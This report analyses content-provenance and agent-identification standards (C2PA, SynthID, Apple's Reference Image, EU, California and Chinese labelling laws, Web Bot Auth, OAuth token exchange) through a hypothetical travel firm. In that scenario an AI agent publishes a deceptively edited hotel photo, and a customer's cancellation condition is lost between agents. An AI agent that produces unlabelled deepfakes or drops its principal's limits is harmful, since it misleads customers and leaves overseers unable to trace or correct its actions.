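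Using both systems on the same file does not by itself create this link. OpenAI describes C2PA and SynthID as two layers that reinforce each other, and its checker looks for both. If the mark contains no reference number and the website has dropped the manifest, the customer learns only that OpenAI's tools processed the photo.

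## Are provenance standards widely used, and do laws lock them in?

C2PA has hundreds of member companies, and Google has watermarked billions of files, but neither number measures how often someone looking at a picture learns where it came from. This matters because a standard locks in its users only if other people's products read it. Four measures of adoption are easy to confuse: how many organisations have joined, how many products C2PA has certified, how many files carry a signature, and how many viewers see the provenance information.

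### Members, products and files

The Apple news site 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that over 500 companies had joined C2PA. Companies can join without using the standard. For example, Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its own AI website.

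C2PA's public lists of certified products and approved certificate issuers are better evidence, but their length is a poor guide to use, because a phone that sells in the millions may take up a single entry, just as a small company's editing tool does. Google's Pixel 10 is the most important example, because its camera app signs photos by default and reached the conformance programme's second assurance level in 2025. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign photos, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Canon and Nikon have since added C2PA to some cameras, although Nikon later suspended its service.

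Only rough totals exist for signed files. Indicator wrote in March 2026 that companies had applied billions of machine-readable tags to AI content, but that count includes more than C2PA records. A small test in September 2026 gives a better idea of how common C2PA records are. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools. Six, including those of OpenAI, Google and Adobe, attached C2PA records that the Verify website could read. Three others, including Meta's, used only ordinary metadata, and one added only a visible mark.

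Some publishers also sign their own work. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. On 6 October 2026, the UK government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it would test the technology on some of its digital content over the following weeks. The aim was to let journalists and the public use a free Adobe tool to check whether a file came from an official channel. The trial is small and relies on people visiting a separate website to check a file.

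### What reaches the viewer

Three audits have tested whether social media platforms label AI content. In each, the auditors uploaded files they had made with AI tools and recorded which ones received a label.

| Audit | Uploads | Share that the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
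| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labelling has probably improved. Indicator ran both of the earlier audits, and every platform except Instagram did better in the second. But the September audit used different tools and far fewer files, so it's hard to tell how much has changed since March. Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% may be partly due to these differences.

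IPTC, the organization that maintains a standard set of terms for how a picture was made, explains some of the failures in the March audit. Meta's AI tool put the term for AI-made content in a file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both, but it understood OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the C2PA specification. So two companies can both follow C2PA and still produce files that a platform treats differently.

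Similar gaps remained in September. TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content, but it didn't label either of the OpenAI files, which came from a tool that attaches both C2PA records and SynthID. X labelled files from Google, OpenAI, Runway and its own Grok, but none from Adobe, one of C2PA's founders.

A label also contains much less than the record behind it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows how several platforms displayed the same signed picture in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically showed a Content Credentials icon, which viewers could select for details. In the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok examples, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add it. If the travel firm posted its photo of the false garden on one of those three platforms, a customer might see that AI was involved, but not which tool made the edit or when.

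Saving the photo would not help much either. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were mainly the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors look for. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own label to downloaded files.

These tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts about subjects such as war, floods and elections, and identified 43 deepfakes among 400 of them. Platforms had labelled only 14 of these deepfakes. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

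Advertising is closer to the travel firm's business. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection software. The company examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-made media. Some of those flags may be wrong, but even if half were, almost none of the remaining files would have disclosed AI use.

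### Apple builds its own system

The clearest test of C2PA's hold on the market came in September 2026, when Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone's Reference Image feature proves that a photo came from a real camera, but does not use C2PA. The feature is optional and works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

Suppose a hotel manager uses it to photograph the car park. Apple (2026) and Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describe the steps:

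1. The camera sensor restarts in a strict mode that prevents its own software from changing the picture.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixels before they reach the phone's operating system. It created its secret key in the factory and never releases it.
3. The phone's security chip signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom.
4. The phone stores the signed data as a "digital negative".
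5. If the manager wants a viewable reference image, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service that Apple designed so that even Apple cannot see the data.
6. The service checks the signatures and confirms that the sensor belongs to that phone. It turns the raw data into a picture, and Apple signs the result.

Each reference image also has an earliest and a latest possible capture time. The phone fetches a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the newest. It requests another after taking the photo. If the first is from 13:52 and the second from 14:06, the manager took the photo between those times. The first timestamp is part of what the sensor signed, and nobody could have known it in advance, so the photo cannot be older. The second shows that the data already existed at 14:06. If the phone loses its connection, the system still works,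 but the interval can be much longer. An ordinary C2PA timestamp supplies only the latest possible time.

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so a stranger can't use it to tell which phone took a photo or whether two photos came from the same phone. Apple can still cancel a single photo or every photo from one sensor. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that it keeps a private record linking photos to sensors for this purpose. Each device checks photos against a list it stores locally, so the check doesn't reveal which photo its owner is looking at.

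After Nikon's Z6 III camera signed false pictures, the company had to invalidate honest photographers' certificates too. Apple can invalidate only the false photos' signatures, and it also makes the software that displays the photos.

### Why Apple did not rely on C2PA

Apple gives two main reasons. First, systems based on C2PA attach their records after the phone or camera has processed the picture. An attacker might feed in false pixels or take over the operating system before signing, and viewers could not tell. Second, Apple says these systems can put photographers at risk by tying a picture to a particular device or person.

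The first objection is a good criticism of existing products, but C2PA does not prevent a camera maker from signing at the sensor. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that Apple could have built the whole system on C2PA, which would have let other companies' software read the result. The second objection is weaker because C2PA removed people's names from its core standard in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photo so that outsiders cannot link the photos.

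Apple may also have made this decision partly to keep control. It makes the sensor, the phone, the cloud service and the viewing software, so it doesn't need a committee's agreement to change any of them.

### What Gregory and the critics think

Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. He also praises Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity and for preparing for failures. WITNESS has worked on trustworthy photography for more than a decade, and Gregory helped assess the potential harms of C2PA. Apple briefed him before the launch.

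He points out that Apple has not said whether its fraud checks look for photos of a screen. Someone could display the false garden on a good monitor and photograph it with an iPhone, and the sensor would produce a valid signature for the photo. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem. Apple runs an AI model that checks whether the raw data looks like the output of one of its sensors, but a photo of a screen comes from a genuine sensor.

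The developers also objected that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Outsiders cannot link two photos, but Apple's private record links each photo to a sensor, and a factory record links the sensor to a phone. A court might order Apple to hand over these records, which would help a fraud victim find the fraudster but could also endanger a journalist. Another of Schneier's readers worried that someone could misuse the power to cancel photos by declaring a journalist's phone compromised, which would discredit all the pictures taken with it.

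### Is there a gateway between Apple and C2PA?

Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple's system might become a silo that C2PA tools could not read. According to Gregory, Apple has promised to let other companies' viewers show reference images in future. A news website could then display one, but that would not make it a Content Credential.

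A converter seems technically possible. A C2PA tool could check Apple's signature, list the reference image as an ingredient and record that the check succeeded. Recipients of the final file would have to trust the converter's report unless the file also contained the original reference image. The converter would also need a way to learn that Apple had cancelled a photo. A C2PA manifest could add a list of later edits, which Apple's system does not record.

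Apple's choice suggests that C2PA is not yet locked in for cameras. In Arthur's model, newcomers pass over the technology they prefer once enough other people use its rival. Apple lost little by staying outside C2PA, because most platforms show viewers few of C2PA's records. A smaller phone maker could not copy Apple so easily, because it would need its own sensor, cloud service and viewing software.

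Apple does use a shared standard, Google's SynthID, to mark AI-edited photos. The same phone can therefore depend on Google's system for altered photos and Apple's own for unaltered ones.

### EU law requires marking but does not choose a method

Governments could lock in a standard that companies have not fully adopted. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that generates content, normally the company that offers it under its own name, to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the law does not specify which one to use, so ordinary metadata, C2PA and watermarks are all candidates.

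The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The law therefore began to cover most existing tools only this week, so the September audit shows what platforms and tools did before the later deadline. Days after the rule first applied, Indicator reported finding detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one of those detectors.

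A code of practice gives more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the final version, from June, as voluntary. Under the code's first draft, from December 2025, providers were to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. C2PA and SynthID together would fit that description, as would other pairs. The Commission has confirmed that companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, so many may prefer its methods to an untested alternative, which could narrow the choices that the law leaves open.

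Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the travel case, the deployer is the operator. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer need not have technical control over the system, as long as it decides how and for what purpose to use it. The travel firm would therefore have to label the photo even if its agent chose the edit and no employee saw the result. The false garden would probably count as a deepfake, because replacing an object changes the substance of the picture and viewers would take the garden for a real place.

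If the travel firm had hired a marketing agency without deciding whether or how the agency used AI, the agency would be the deployer instead. Platforms that only host the photo are not deployers, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the mark.

The EU rules are less relevant to the booking. Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. If the booking agent wrote to a hotel receptionist, the receptionist would have to be able to tell that it was an AI. But the customer's condition disappeared when one agent passed the request to another, and Article 50(1) covers only interactions with people.

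### California describes a standard without naming it

California's SB 942 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. A 2025 law, AB 853, postponed its start date from January to 2 August 2026.

These companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made pictures, videos and audio. As far as is feasible and reasonable, it must convey:

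- the name of the company
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier

The disclosure can contain these details itself or link to a permanent website that does. It must also be consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Text is exempt.

This is much more than the yes or no that some watermark checkers give. It would help the customer find out which software altered the photo, and the time would help establish the order of events. The identifier could in principle lead to an entry in the company's logs, but SB 942 does not specify what it must identify. The law also requires each company to offer a free detection tool that does not reveal information someone could reasonably link to a particular user. The customer could learn which image service made the garden, but would have to ask the service or go to court to learn that the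 travel firm had used it.

AB 853 extends the rules to other businesses. From January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, show users what it contains, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed a disclosure by default, as far as is feasible and consistent with such specifications.

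The law does not name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate for meeting its requirements. Apple's Reference Image probably doesn't qualify, because it is one company's design and users have to switch it on. Apple may therefore need a second system, such as C2PA, for phones it first produces for sale in California from 2028.

California law puts its duties on the AI tool and the platform, so the travel firm does not have to label the photo, and it makes no difference whether a person or an agent ordered the edit. If the agent used a tool with fewer than a million users, the hidden disclosure would not be required.

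### China specifies its own metadata field

China made the most specific technical choice. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add both visible and hidden labels. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, defines the hidden label as a metadata field called "AIGC". The field records whether the content is AI-made, the name or code of the service that produced it, and that service's reference number for the content. Platforms that distribute the file add their own name or code and reference number. Companies can use two reserved places in the field for security data. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

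Platforms must look for the hidden label and show users a visible notice if they find it. If the label is missing, platforms must still warn users when the poster declares that the content is AI-made or when the platform detects signs that it is.

If the travel case happened in China, the image service would have to label the picture, and the travel firm would have to declare it when posting. The firm would still have this duty if an agent posted the picture for it. The firm could ask the image service for a copy without the visible label, but the service would then have to make the firm's responsibility clear in the user agreement and, for at least six months, keep records of who received the copy. If the customer complained in time, the authorities could use the reference number and those records to find the firm.

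This does more to identify the operator than the EU and California rules do. However, the field doesn't have to be digitally signed, so anyone who can edit metadata might be able to change or delete it. The measures forbid malicious tampering but don't make it technically impossible.

A company that sells worldwide can put the Chinese field and a C2PA manifest in the same file. But if a platform then writes its own number into a part of the file that the signer did not exclude from the hash, the manifest will fail its checks until someone adds a new one.

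### How the laws compare

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law choose a technology? | No | It describes a type of standard | Yes, a metadata field |
| What must the hidden mark convey? | That the content is AI-made | Company, system, version, time and identifier | AI origin, service and reference number |
| Who has duties when an agent publishes an altered photo? | The tool's provider and the operator | The tool's provider and, from 2027, large platforms | The AI service, the user who posts and the platform |
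| Must the mark name the operator? | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for the travel case. The EU and China both impose duties on the firm, but a customer who sees only the photo might still not know which firm to complain about. None of the three laws requires the mark to identify the running copy of the agent or its principal's instructions. The prompt might contain those instructions, but the provider can keep the prompt in its private logs.

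### How locked in are provenance standards?

As of December 2026, C2PA is only loosely locked in. Cameras, AI tools and many published files depend on it, but platforms still ignore or discard many of its records, and Apple could launch a rival system without losing much. Platforms can change which signals they read by updating their own software. Changing standards would cause more problems for owners of cameras that can't receive updates and for anyone holding old files that new tools no longer recognise.

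From January 2027, a California law could make it much harder to switch to a new provenance format. Platforms will have to read data that follows widely adopted specifications, but a new format may struggle to become widely adopted until platforms read it. This would favor C2PA and any other standard that qualified before the platforms finished their software. Platforms could still choose to support a better format, and lawmakers could amend the law, but either would take longer than changing C2PA's specification.

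Gateways reduce the risk of choosing the wrong format. A watermark can help find a lost manifest, and a file can hold several kinds of record at once. None of this would help the customer if every record omitted the travel firm's name.

The EU could probably have avoided that omission by requiring businesses to put their names on the deepfakes they publish. It already distinguishes between private users and businesses that deploy AI, so the rule would not have exposed a private person who shares an edited picture. C2PA's optional identity assertion could have carried the name. It is less clear that the benefit would have justified the burden, especially as a dishonest firm might ignore the rule. Lawmakers can still add such a requirement without replacing existing formats, but it would apply only to pictures published afterwards.

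## How do websites recognise AI agents, and what would Web Bot Auth fix in place?

The marking laws apply to the photo of the false garden, but the booking produced no file to mark. A program made the booking by sending requests to the hotel's website, and the hotel could use only those requests to tell whether it was dealing with a person or an AI agent.

### What a website can see today

Browsers and bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically, send websites a short line of text called the user-agent string, which names the software. Nobody checks it, so any program can use any name. A program can have an honest reason to use another's name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026), engineers at the network company Cloudflare and at Google, point out that an agent may operate an ordinary Chromium browser and need to look like one for pages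 to display properly.

A website can also publish a file called robots.txt, which tells bots which pages they may visit. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, notes that the file states a preference but cannot enforce it. The file also refers to bots by their user-agent strings, so a site may punish a well-behaved bot for something an impostor did under its name.

Sites usually enforce their rules by blocking network addresses, which works badly for a small company that rents its servers. If the travel firm's agent moves to a new address, it loses any good reputation it had at the old one and may inherit a bad one. A blocked address also stays blocked for its next user, who has no way to find out why.

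Estimates of bot traffic vary. Nottingham put non-human, non-browser traffic at 30% at a July 2025 meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Nottingham's *Web Bot Auth* cites an estimate by the security company Imperva that 51% of web traffic was automated in 2024. The first figure leaves out agents that operate a browser, which are the hardest to recognise. Sites can't count the agents they mistake for people, so it is hard to measure how often that happens.

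### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows why an agent's developer might not want it to be recognised. Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

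Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent that was useful to Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could withdraw another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon.

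The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. It held that "the user", not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

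The court considered only two laws, at a preliminary stage, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar this kind of traffic. Amazon can also still try to block the Assistant by technical means, but it has to recognise the Assistant first. Whether a site can turn an agent away therefore depends largely on whether the agent declares itself.

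The ruling might not protect the booking company in the travel case. Comet's Assistant works through the user's own browser, while the booking company's agent would probably visit the hotel's website from the company's servers. A court could decide that the company, not the customer, had accessed the site.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the unchecked name with a digital signature. The IETF is developing it, and Meunier and Major wrote the main draft. If the travel firm's agent used it to visit the hotel's website, it would work like this:

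1. The firm creates a secret key and a public key, and publishes the public key on a page of its own website, travelfirm.example.
2. The agent prepares a request to the hotel's site and adds a header called Signature-Agent, which contains the firm's web address.
3. The agent signs selected parts of the request with the secret key, along with the time of signing and an expiry time. In the August 2026 version of the draft, Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours later.
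4. The hotel's site, or a network company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from the firm's page or uses a saved copy. It then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The hotel decides whether to serve, slow down or block the agent.

The agent's identifier is the address of the key page, not the key, so the firm can replace its keys regularly without losing its reputation. If the hotel's site can't reach the key page, the request counts as unverified rather than false.

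### What one signature proves

Suppose the travel firm's agent opens the hotel's page about double rooms to read the cancellation terms. The request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Value | Must the agent sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | hotel.example | Yes, or the full page address |
| Page | /rooms/double | No, but the draft recommends it for agents that want more protection |
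| Type of request | GET, which asks for a page | No, but the same advice applies |
| Signature-Agent | travelfirm.example | Yes |
| Times of signing and expiry | 10:00 and 10:05 | Yes |
| Key ID | A hash of the public key | Yes |
| Nonce, a random value for one use | A long random string | No, but the draft recommends it |
| Body | Empty | No |

An agent that signs only the compulsory parts gets little protection. Anyone who obtained a copy of the request before 10:05 could attach its signature to a different request, such as an order for a room. The hotel's log would then show the travel firm's valid signature next to an order that the firm's agent never sent. Signing the page and the type of request prevents this, and a nonce lets the hotel refuse a reused signature.

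The bigger gap is that the signature covers the body of a request only if the agent adds a hash of it. When the booking company's agent orders a room, the dates and the non-refundable rate would probably be in the body. Meunier and Major explain that most automated requests only fetch a page, and that a compulsory hash would make agents store data they would otherwise send straight away. An optional hash is sensible for a search engine, but it could leave the terms of the room booking unsigned.

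A site may also check one signature and then give the agent a temporary pass for the rest of its visit. This saves computing time, but the agent's later requests would not need signatures.

Old signatures may be hard to check in a later dispute because operators remove expired keys from their pages. The hotel would need to save the public key with the request, and a court might have to take the hotel's word for where the key came from.

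### The five questions

The signature only partly identifies the software. An operator that wants websites to distinguish between its agents should give each one its own key and key page, but these don't reveal the model or the system prompt. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a proposal from Cloudflare and Amazon, would let an operator publish a machine-readable description of its agent, though the description's reliability would depend on the operator.

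All running copies of an agent would normally use the same key page, so the signature doesn't distinguish between them. The nonce is different for every request, so if the hotel and the travel firm both recorded it, they might be able to match a request to the copy that sent it. The draft doesn't require them to record it.

The key page's address often leads to the operator, although Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent. If the travel firm rented its agent from an AI company, the signature might identify the AI company instead, much as a C2PA signature usually identifies the maker of the image tool. A request can have several signatures, so both companies could sign, but neither has to. The August version forbids tying a key to an individual, to protect privacy. An operator with something to hide can switch to another address.

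The signed times help establish the order of events, although they come from the agent's own clock. The working group's charter excludes connections between agents, so the standard would not cover the handover in which the customer's condition about free cancellation disappeared. The charter also excludes websites' programming interfaces, so the standard might not cover the purchase either, if the booking company's agent used the hotel's programming interface instead of its public website.

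The signature does not answer the remaining question, who authorised the act and within what limits.

### Why the end user is missing

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page tells the group to authenticate the agent, not the person it works for. Part of the reason appears in the original request to form the group, which described uses involving AI agents as "more uncertain and complex" than others and left most of them out to keep the work manageable. The final charter includes AI agents that visit websites for their users, but still excludes authenticating those users.

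The hotel sees the same identity for every customer of the booking company. If one customer used the agent to make fraudulent bookings, the hotel could either block the agent and lose the honest customers too, or ask the booking company, which would control the evidence, to identify the customer responsible.

The choice also fits poorly with the Amazon ruling. The court held that the user had accessed the site, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature would have identified Perplexity. Amazon could still identify the user from their account login. The login and signature together would show that an agent was using the account, but not what the user had allowed it to buy.

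The draft lets an agent sign additional headers, so another standard could partly solve the problem by defining a header for the customer's instructions. The hotel would still need a way to confirm that the instructions came from the customer, and the charter rules out work on a common vocabulary for what bots intend to do.

### The dispute in the working group

The IETF formed the group in October 2025. At its meeting in Montréal on 4 November, according to minutes from the IETF (2025), several participants objected that nobody had defined the problem. They included Eric Rescorla and RFC 9170 co-author Martin Thomson. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites cared about a bot's identity or only about its behaviour. The chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals, and David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

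Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can put someone else's public key on their own page. A fraudster could copy the travel firm's key to fraud.example, and a careless site might conclude that the same company ran both. The August draft tells sites to look up the address and the key together, never the key alone. It also recommends that a key page carry a signature made with each key it lists, which someone who had only copied the key could not produce. These measures answer Hoyland's objection, but the fraudster could still register a similar address, such as travel-firm.example, and publish a new key there. DMARC has the same limitation for email.

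Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote that he and Hoyland feared the signatures might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries the request, which would make a stolen signature much harder to reuse. Meunier and Major's draft instead works without changes to the encryption software, so that signatures can pass through the proxies that many sites use.

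The most serious objection is that Web Bot Auth could harm the open web. Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from the magazine Consumer Reports that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. *Mission Critical Web Data*, a set of slides, predicts that sites will block their opponents, as X might block a group that monitors online hate. The digital rights group EFF argues that journalists, researchers and archives depend on automated access.

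Supporters reply that sites already block bots, with worse tools. Nottingham argues that reliable identification would help bots whose operators don't control their own network addresses, and Meunier said in Montréal that one aim was fair access for bots. Meunier and Major add that signing is voluntary and that a missing signature proves nothing about the sender. These are good arguments against the claim that Web Bot Auth makes things worse for every small operator, but Gillmor's objection still stands because the draft also lets each site refuse unsigned requests from bots.

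Nottingham's draft tried to settle what the standard was for:

| What a website might want to do | Does it need a bot's real-world identity? | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bots that send too many requests | No | Not much |
| Admit some bots and block others | Yes, for lists of named bots | Yes |
| Show bots different content | Usually | Probably, if the bot's operator has not agreed |
| Audit how bots behave | Not always, but some uses of the results do | No |
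| Exclude bots from visitor statistics | No | No |

Accountability falls mainly under auditing, which almost nobody opposes. But a site can use the same signature to audit an agent and to exclude it. The group discussed the draft in April 2026 and had not adopted it when it expired in October.

At its July meeting, the group scheduled equal time for signed requests and for *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a proposal that would let sites limit bots without tying requests to a particular sender. On 1 September it adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working document, and the text can still change. The work is behind schedule, since the charter had planned to send a specification for final review in April.

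### Who signs and who checks

Most web requests have no signature, and adoption figures are sparse. *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog post from spring 2026, reports that OpenAI signed requests from its Operator agent and that Google was experimenting with signatures. It lists Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the hosting company Vercel as checking signatures. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that by mid-2026 Google still signed only some of its bots' requests. Meunier and Major's August draft lists eleven programs or code examples for signing requests and three for checking them. Six of the fourteen are in Cloudflare's code repository.

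One of Cloudflare's engineers co-wrote the draft, and the company supplies much of the software and checks signatures for the websites it protects. But the standard does not give Cloudflare a formal veto. Any company can publish a key page without buying a certificate, and a hotel with its own server could use one of the free programs for checking signatures.

But a valid signature does not tell the hotel whether to trust travelfirm.example. Someone has to decide which addresses to accept, and a hotel would probably leave that to its network company. A new travel firm might then need approval from a few network companies before its agent could reach most hotels. Nottingham warned in Montréal that bots' reputations would build up over time and could lead to centralisation. There are commercial incentives too. *Mission Critical Web Data* notes that Akamai, TollBit and Skyfire already sell ways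 to charge crawlers for access.

Under its charter, the group is meant to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and Cloudflare has joined an initiative with Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* campaign to keep the web anonymous by default. These are reasons to doubt that Cloudflare wants every visitor to carry an identity. But concentration could still result if many small websites accept the same default settings.

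It could also affect evidence. A network company may check the signature and pass only the result to the hotel. If the customer's dispute reached court, the hotel might have only a record that the agent was verified, with the signature itself in the network company's logs, if the company had kept them.

### How firmly is it locked in?

As of December 2026, Web Bot Auth is much easier to change than C2PA. A few large companies do most of the known signing and checking, and they can update their software quickly. The working group can still rewrite the draft or ask for changes to its charter.

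Even so, an installed base has started to form. The Signature-Agent header first contained plain text and later a labelled list. Some agents still send the old form, so the draft lets sites accept it, but new signatures must use the list. This gateway works because software can tell the two forms apart by their first character.

Once websites have built their access rules and logs around key-page addresses, switching to a different kind of identifier would force them to redo those rules, and agents could lose their reputations. Companies would also have a reason to use one well-known address for everything, since a separate address for each running copy would have no reputation. An early choice that helps websites recognise honest bots could therefore make operators less likely to ever identify individual copies.

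Extra signed headers could carry other facts, such as the operator's name and the customer's limits. The group expects a separate specification to cover delegation. Web software normally ignores unfamiliar headers, so older sites would keep working but would not check the new information.

It is less clear that the group passed over a better design. Brian Campbell suggested in Montréal that agents could prove their identity with a certificate when they connect, which he thought would take fewer resources. That might make impersonation harder, but it would authenticate the connection and leave no signature on each request, so it would provide worse evidence.

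The group would probably do better to make a hash of the body compulsory only when an agent submits an order or changes something on a site. The IETF standardised a header for such hashes in 2024, and the draft already lets agents sign it. Orders are small, so hashing them should add little overhead, and search engines would be unaffected. If the group added this rule after the standard was in wide use, hotels would have to either refuse orders from older agents or keep accepting orders whose terms nobody had signed.

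## How is it recorded who authorised an agent to act?

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent to a website but does not identify the person the agent works for. The usual way to record that person's permission is OAuth 2.0, a standard the IETF published in 2012. People use it when they let a calendar app read their email without giving it their password. The app receives an access token, a string that represents a limited permission, and sends it with every request.

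### How a customer gives an agent access

Suppose the customer in the travel case has an account with the hotel, including a saved card, and wants the travel firm's agent to book through it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's usual procedure for this situation:

1. The agent sends the customer's browser to the hotel's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and lists the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
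2. The customer logs in on the hotel's page and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the travel firm with a one-time code, and the agent trades the code for a token.
4. The agent attaches the token to its booking request. The hotel's booking system checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The token has separate fields for the customer and the agent, so the hotel's log can show that the travel firm's agent made the booking on the customer's behalf. The travel firm never learns the customer's password.

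### Agents that borrow a person's login

Many agents skip this procedure and use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, told NIST in comments that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. If the customer denied choosing the non-refundable room, the hotel's records could not show whether the customer or the agent chose it. Members of the group that wrote the comments report that private equity firms use AI assistants that log in to email and document systems this way.

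It is hard to say how many organisations let agents inherit human credentials. Otsuka and colleagues say that some do, but give no percentage. They cite figures of 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% for those that run agents on shared API keys. These figures may come from different survey questions, so the remaining third is not a reliable estimate of borrowed logins. A shared key is little better than a borrowed login as evidence of who authorised an agent, since it identifies only an account.

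NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments and talks with industry, also calls credential sharing common. It predicts that consumer agents will be the harder case, because a company has little control over an agent that its customer chose. It concludes that the secure option will also have to be the easy one.

At present, the easiest way for an agent to act for someone is to use that person's login, which works on any website without the site's cooperation. OAuth works only if the site runs an authorisation server and offers suitable scopes.

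### Following the booking through token exchange

The travel firm's agent hands the purchase to the booking company's agent, which also needs permission. The first agent could forward the token it received, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because the token could be stolen from each additional holder.

The alternative is token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program swaps one token for another. Assume, to keep the example simple, that the hotel's authorisation server issues all the tokens:

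1. The travel firm's agent sends its request and its token to the booking company's agent.
2. The booking company's agent sends that token to the authorisation server, along with a second token that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks both. The first token may also name a party that is allowed to act for the customer.
4. The server issues a new token, which the booking company's agent presents to the hotel.

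The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "bookings.hotel.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796515200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent.bookingcompany.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent.travelfirm.example"
    }
  }
}
```

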